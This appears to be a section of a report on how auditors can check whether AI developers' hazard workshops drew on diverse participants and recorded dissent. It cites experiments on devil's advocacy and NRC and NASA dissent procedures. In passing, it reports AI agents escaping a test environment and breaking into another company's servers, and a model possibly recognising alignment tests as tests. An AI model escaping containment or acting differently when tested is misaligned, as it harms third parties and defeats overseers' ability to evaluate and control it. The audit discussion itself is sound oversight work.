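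The auditor then has to find out who contributed. Internal audit can replace each code in the disposition log with a group, such as "infrastructure engineer", so that management doesn't see names. If a group attended every session and raised nothing, its members may have had nothing to add, or they may have felt unable to speak. The raw slips and separate interviews can help the auditor tell which.

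### What removing each group would have cost

Rastogi and colleagues' simulation suggests a useful test for a hazard log, in which the auditor removes everything one group raised and counts the entries that no longer have a source.

Of the invented developer's nine new entries, four came only from people outside the safety team. The safety team helped to raise two, and the other three are the ones that someone drafted before the exercises. Here is what the register would have lost if each group had stayed away:

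| Group removed | New entries lost | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 1 | A hazard that one of the team's own testers found during red teaming |
| Infrastructure engineers | 2 | Backups that wait behind "urgent" jobs, and staff who are afraid to switch the agents off |
| Outside testers | 1 | Agents that undo one another's security settings |
| Engineers and outside testers together | 4 | The three hazards in the two rows above, and the account that can delete both live data and backups |

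The last row is larger than the two rows above it combined because an engineer and an outside tester each reported the account separately. That entry would have been lost only if both groups had stayed away. An auditor who removed only one group at a time would underestimate what a company loses by keeping the whole search inside its safety team.

The safety team may have been useful despite its low figure. It had probably written the January draft, and it may have contributed facts that made other people's hazards clearer. The test also can't show what absent groups, such as customer support, would have raised, because they don't appear in the table.

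Large groups tend to have more unique candidates simply because they have more members. Rastogi and colleagues avoided this by drawing equal numbers of ratings from each side. An auditor with a small log can instead remove a group, then repeatedly remove the same number of people at random, and compare how many candidates are lost. If removing four engineers loses no more candidates than removing four random people, their profession may not have mattered much. With only nine new entries, the auditor should repeat the test on all 60 candidates and treat any small difference as inconclusive.

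These numbers, like counts of new entries, are easy to inflate, for example by asking each outsider for several far-fetched hazards. The auditor should therefore also check what happened to the candidate hazards.

### Secrecy, inexperience and token seats

Companies will object that they can't show outsiders an unreleased model or a map of their infrastructure. Sometimes they are right, particularly about unfixed security flaws. But an outsider can say a lot about "several hundred agents that can edit shared code and leave notes for one another" without seeing the model or knowing any server names. A company can also invite staff from an unrelated product, or have outsiders sign a confidentiality agreement and work on a copy of the system with the sensitive data removed. Secrecy is a good reason to keep certain facts from certain people, so the auditor should ask for a written reason for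 each exclusion and not accept "confidential" beside every outside name.

Outsiders also often lack knowledge. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants struggled at first, despite 20 minutes of training, and improved markedly after their first success. Fourteen of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short. A company that gives outsiders an hour and a slide deck will probably conclude that they have little to offer. It would do better to pair them with an engineer who can answer questions, and to tell everyone at the start what each person knows about. Nicholson and colleagues list telling people who knows what among the measures that have improved both information sharing and decisions in hidden-profile experiments.

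The most serious objection to auditing participation is that it will encourage quotas, and quotas will produce token seats. A company could invite one nurse, one customer and one academic to meet a quota, then ignore all three. This is a real danger if the auditor only counts participants, but much less of one if the auditor traces what people raised into the register, because nothing a token guest raised will appear there.

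Each invitation should also name the knowledge the company lacks, such as "has run a hospital's computer systems during an outage". A token guest is less likely to fit that description than "external stakeholder". For the most important gaps, the company should invite two people so they can support each other if the rest of the room disagrees.

### Can language models fill the empty seats?

A company that can't find a nurse might ask a language model to play one. Rastogi and colleagues tested something similar by telling a small model to rate images as, for example, an Asian woman in a particular age group. Its ratings correlated with those of real people in the group at 0.23 on average, up from 0.02 when the prompt contained no demographic information, but still a poor match. Today's much larger models may do better, but even a model that accurately predicts a group's average rating could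 miss an image that troubled only a few of its members.

Groups of models also have trouble combining information that is divided among them. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. A single agent with all the information was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.1% for groups with the information divided among their members, and larger groups did worse. People had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, scoring 60.4% with full information and 38.5% after discussing divided information.

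A simple set of communication rules substantially improved the agents' results, and newer models may need less help. But *Consilience* (August 2026) still describes the existing methods as only partial solutions.

Simulated participants have a more basic limitation in a hazard workshop, which is that they have no private knowledge to pool. Personas that run on the same model and read the same briefing all know the same things, and in the panels that Lorenz and Fritz ran they soon came close to agreement. A persona playing the invented developer's queue engineer could discuss job queues fluently, but it wouldn't know that backups wait in the same queue unless someone had given it that fact in writing.

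Personas are still useful for preparing a session. A model playing a hospital administrator might suggest ten ways an outage could harm patients, and a real administrator could then say which are realistic and what is missing. The company should list personas separately from people in its records, and the auditor shouldn't count personas as attendees or accept a model playing a customer as evidence that a customer took part.

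## Checking whether dissent was voiced and recorded

Inviting people who doubt that the agents are ready achieves little if they keep quiet or the minutes leave out what they said. When the minutes read "the group agreed", an auditor needs to know whether anyone disagreed at first and, if so, what changed their mind.

### Appointed critics and sincere dissenters

Many organisations try to guarantee some disagreement by appointing a *devil's advocate*, who argues against the plan whatever they think of it. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments on this practice. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

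Such experiments often included, for comparison, an approach in which people relied on an expert's advice and nobody argued against it. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found both devil's advocacy and *dialectical inquiry* improved on this approach. In dialectical inquiry, a group debates the plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two techniques in 25 groups. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

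An appointed critic may be better than none, but worse than someone who really disagrees. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case, and read arguments that they thought came from three other people. Two agreed with the participant that the award should be low, and in some conditions the third argued for a high one. Some participants believed that this was the third person's true opinion, while others believed that the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

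*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, measuring the number and quality of the solutions people produced. One advocate was known to agree with the assigned position, one was known to disagree with it, and the third's real opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. The first advocate believed the argument too, so the role alone seems to have weakened it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

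Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey reached a similar result in 2002 in a study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tended to look for information that supported their first choice. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did.

Varol (2018) concludes that devil's advocacy doesn't work, which goes too far given Schwenk's results. A workshop where everyone likes the plan would probably gain from an appointed critic. But the organiser shouldn't give that role to the one engineer who really thinks the agents aren't ready, because colleagues could then dismiss the engineer's objections as part of the job. The minutes should show which objections came from an appointed critic, because those objections aren't evidence that anyone felt free to disagree. The auditor can ask the critic afterwards which of those objections they believed.

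More disagreement isn't always better. When De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of working teams, those that reported more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse. This may be because struggling teams argue more, but a company still has a good reason to record a disagreement, decide and move on.

### Private ratings and formal dissent

The easiest useful record to make is a private rating of each candidate hazard before and after the discussion, as in the IDEA protocol. The early rating matters because people give way to a majority. Nemeth says a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a single challenger, even a mistaken one, can free others to think for themselves.

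Anyone who still disagrees after the discussion should be able to attach a short minority report to the decision, and the decision-maker should have to answer it. Financial auditors in the United States already work under a similar rule. Their files must record disagreements within the audit team about the final conclusions on significant matters, and the basis for resolving them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its staff two formal ways to disagree. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can file a *non-concurrence*, which goes to the manager who must sign it. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a *differing professional opinion*. A panel reviews the opinion, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal.

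In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion about whether the plant met its licence requirements for earthquakes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected it, turned down his appeal in 2014 and released the file. Readers can follow the case from Peck's objection to the final decision and see the reasons for it, even if they think the NRC was wrong.

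NRC staff file only a handful of these opinions a year. They may settle most disagreements informally, or they may be afraid to file. In 2018 an internal NRC study of reprisal found that some employees who had raised differing views believed it had hurt their careers, and that others kept quiet because they expected the same. Such beliefs don't prove that anyone retaliated, but they are enough to deter staff from filing.

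NASA strengthened its procedure for handling dissent after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. During the flight, engineers wanted images of the wing that foam had struck, but managers did not obtain them. The investigators found that organisational barriers had stifled professional differences of opinion. Under NASA's current rules, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or raise a *formal dissent*. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and send the document to the next level of management.

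An AI developer could copy this almost unchanged. The middle option is especially useful because it lets an engineer record a doubt without starting a dispute. The joint document also stops a manager from summarising the engineer's argument unfairly.

Dissent doesn't have to change the decision to count as voiced and recorded. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might again break off the fuel tank. They put their objections in writing but didn't appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. NASA's administrator decided to launch, and the crew returned safely. One safe flight is weak evidence that the two were wrong, just as a month without incident after deploying AI agents would be weak evidence that a colleague who had objected to deploying them was wrong.

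### Groupthink before and during the pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report criticised the country's failure to learn from exercises such as Alice and Cygnus. It also found that ministers received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and policy options, and did not sufficiently challenge the advice they got. Advisers lacked the freedom to express differing opinions, and *groupthink*, in which a group settles on a shared view without testing it, often undermined their advice. The Inquiry recommended that governments regularly ask outsiders to challenge their plans.

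The Inquiry's second report, on decision-making, published in November 2025, found a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of government during the pandemic, in which the loudest voices prevailed and other people's views, particularly women's, were often ignored.

An auditor needs different tests for shared mistakes and ignored dissent. If everyone in a workshop honestly shares the same mistaken view, the minutes will be accurate and private interviews won't reveal dissent, so the auditor has to look at who was missing and how the organiser framed the question. If people disagreed and nobody listened, their early ratings and their accounts of the workshop should differ from the minutes.

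### What AI developers promise and publish

When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' published frameworks, they looked for a body or process that can challenge management's decisions about risk. OpenAI, G42 and Nvidia shared the highest score on this measure, 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it.

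Eight companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, partly because it commits to interviewing its engineering teams about early warning signs. Whoever organises such interviews could easily add a question about hazards that management has rejected.

The scores for protecting people who speak up varied more. Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI 75%. Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy to a senior officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns. The study puts the other eight companies at 10% or lower, but it also gives one of them, OpenAI, 25% for having a whistleblower policy that doesn't rule out retaliation.

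Most of these promises cover reports of broken rules. An engineer who thinks the head of security was wrong to reject a hazard has no breach to report, so even a company that scored 90% may have no channel for this kind of dissent. The scores also predate Anthropic's current policy.

Pressure for better channels has grown since 2024, when employees of AI companies published an open letter about their right to warn the public. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Saunders (2024), a former employee, told a Senate committee that insiders needed a clear point of contact and legal protection. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but it covers catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53, so a worry about lost backups might not qualify.

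Measure 8.3 of the EU Code comes closer to covering ordinary disagreement. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people actually use.

Some disagreement about AI risk reaches the public. Anthropic published its 2025 pilot risk report with reviews by its own stress-testing team and by METR. The core team behind the report wrote that it didn't endorse every concern in the reviews, and Anthropic chose to publish without waiting for consensus. METR (2026) listed disagreements in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The main one was that the model might have recognised some alignment tests as tests, which would weaken the results.

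METR later disagreed more sharply. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. A company could keep its internal minority reports in the same way, so readers can see what the critic first wrote and what changed after management replied.

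But the reviewers' job was to criticise the report, and they were commenting on a nearly finished document. A junior engineer who objects in a hazard workshop has much less protection. Companies also don't always invite such criticism. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and did not.

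### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

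OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company insisted the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons.

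The three give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email, but that it had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three wrote that the dismissals were making current employees afraid to speak.

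Twenty Democratic members of Congress took up the case in a letter on 29 October. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, the letter cites reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The three researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

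An outsider can't tell from this who is right. A company has to protect its secrets, and someone who raises real safety concerns can also break the rules on handling information. But an auditor can see how the dispute affects other evidence without settling it. Employees who believe the researchers lost their jobs for speaking up may raise fewer concerns, even if they are mistaken about the reason.

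Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that someone in a workshop disagreed with its conclusion. If dissenters speak up and have their dissent recorded 80% of the time, unanimous minutes lower that chance to (0.3 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or about 8%. If fear reduces that rate to 10%, the chance falls only to about 28%, so the minutes are almost no evidence of agreement, even if they were written honestly.

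People who are afraid can also voice disagreement where an auditor can't search, such as on private phones or in disappearing messages. The official account may leave out dissent that someone did voice. The lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Congress did not mention those warnings.

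### Following a minority view to a decision

As with an expert panel's estimates, the auditor should start by comparing the earliest private ratings with the final text. Suppose the invented developer had asked the eight people at its pre-mortem to rate the severity of each hazard from 1 to 5, before and after discussing it:

| Hazard | Ratings before | Ratings after | Reason for the change in the minutes |
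|---|---|---|---|
| Agents act on a false note in their shared file | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | An engineer explained that agents read the file before every job. |
| Agents approve one another's code | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | None |

The auditor can check why the ratings of the false note converged. The code review ratings also converged, but nobody wrote down why the person who gave a 5 lowered it to 2.

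The auditor therefore interviews the dissenter alone. In this case, the engineer says a flaw in shared code could reach every customer before a person saw it. When the manager answered that people could never review so many changes, the engineer lowered the rating to end the argument. But the manager had only explained why human review would be difficult, which doesn't make the hazard less severe.

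The auditor should then look for the engineer's objection in the disposition log. If the log shows that the head of security considered it and gave a reason for keeping the low rating, the objection reached the person who decided, even though it is missing from the minutes. If the log contains only the agreed rating of 2, the person who decided probably never heard the objection. An auditor who finds several cases like this should report that the company's records don't reliably convey disagreement to the people who decide, even if each final rating was defensible.

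Outside reviewers have already had this kind of access. For its review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR interviewed key employees and read an unredacted draft of the internal team's review. A draft is especially useful because it may contain criticisms that the team later softened. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can, if a company refuses such access without a good reason. Refusing to let the auditor speak to a known dissenter without a manager present should count against the company much more than losing a page of minutes.

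Finally, the auditor can check what later happened to people who disagreed by comparing their pay, promotions, project assignments and meeting invitations with those of similar colleagues. The auditor should repeat the comparison after a year, since a manager who wants to punish someone may wait for the next appraisal. If a dissenter is no longer invited to hazard workshops, that is a warning sign even if their salary went up.

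When there are only a few dissenters, the number who leave can easily mislead an auditor. If 10% of staff leave each year for ordinary reasons, the chance that at least one of four dissenters will leave within a year is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. The chance that two or more will leave is about 5%, so two departures would justify asking for the reasons. The auditor should also hear the company's side, because people who disagree in workshops can perform badly at work for unrelated reasons.

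### When everyone agrees

People often agree because the answer is obvious. At the invented developer, an engineer tried to delete an activity log and the system blocked the attempt. After that, nobody had much reason to keep arguing that agents could delete the logs, so minutes showing unanimous agreement on that hazard would be unremarkable.

A long run of unanimous decisions can be unlikely even if each person rarely disagrees. Suppose six people consider the developer's 15 rejected hazards, and each has an independent 5% chance of disagreeing with any one rejection. The chance of no disagreement at all is 0.95^90, or about 1%. If clear tests had settled ten of the 15, leaving five open to doubt, the chance would be 0.95^30, or about 21%. People who work together also tend to agree more than independent people, which raises both figures.

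Unanimity is therefore a reason to check the early ratings and interview people, but it is never a finding in itself. If the early ratings also agreed and people can explain their views in their own words, the agreement was probably real. An auditor who treats unanimity as proof that dissent was suppressed would also teach companies to add a token objection to every set of minutes, and those objections are as easy to fake as the minutes themselves.

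### When anonymity fails

Even without names, anyone who knew the developer's three-person panel could tell who had given the 30% estimate, because only one member had read the program that summarises the agents' notes.

Statisticians can protect people who answer sensitive questions by adding chance to their answers, but the method needs a large group. Each employee privately tosses a coin before answering "Have you held back a safety concern this year?" Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth is, and the others answer honestly. A yes then reveals little about any one person. If 260 of 400 employees say yes, about 200 of those answers came from the coin, so roughly 60 of the other 200 people, or 30%, had held back a concern. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With eight employees it would be more than 60 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

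On a small team, the auditor should interview everyone for about the same length of time, so that a long meeting doesn't reveal who dissented. The auditor should also promise only as much confidentiality as they can provide. If only one engineer runs the job queue, telling that engineer "nobody will know" is dishonest, because details about the queue could identify them. The auditor should instead explain who might guess and let the engineer decide what the auditor may use.

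The auditor can often leave the person who made a claim out of the report by testing the claim. If an engineer says privately that the nightly program removes the word "unconfirmed" from the agents' notes, the auditor can run the program on a sample of notes and report the result as the audit's own finding. The auditor should test several other programs at the same time, because testing only that one would point to the engineer. This doesn't work for a complaint about a manager's behaviour, which the auditor may be unable to report in any detail without exposing the person who made it.
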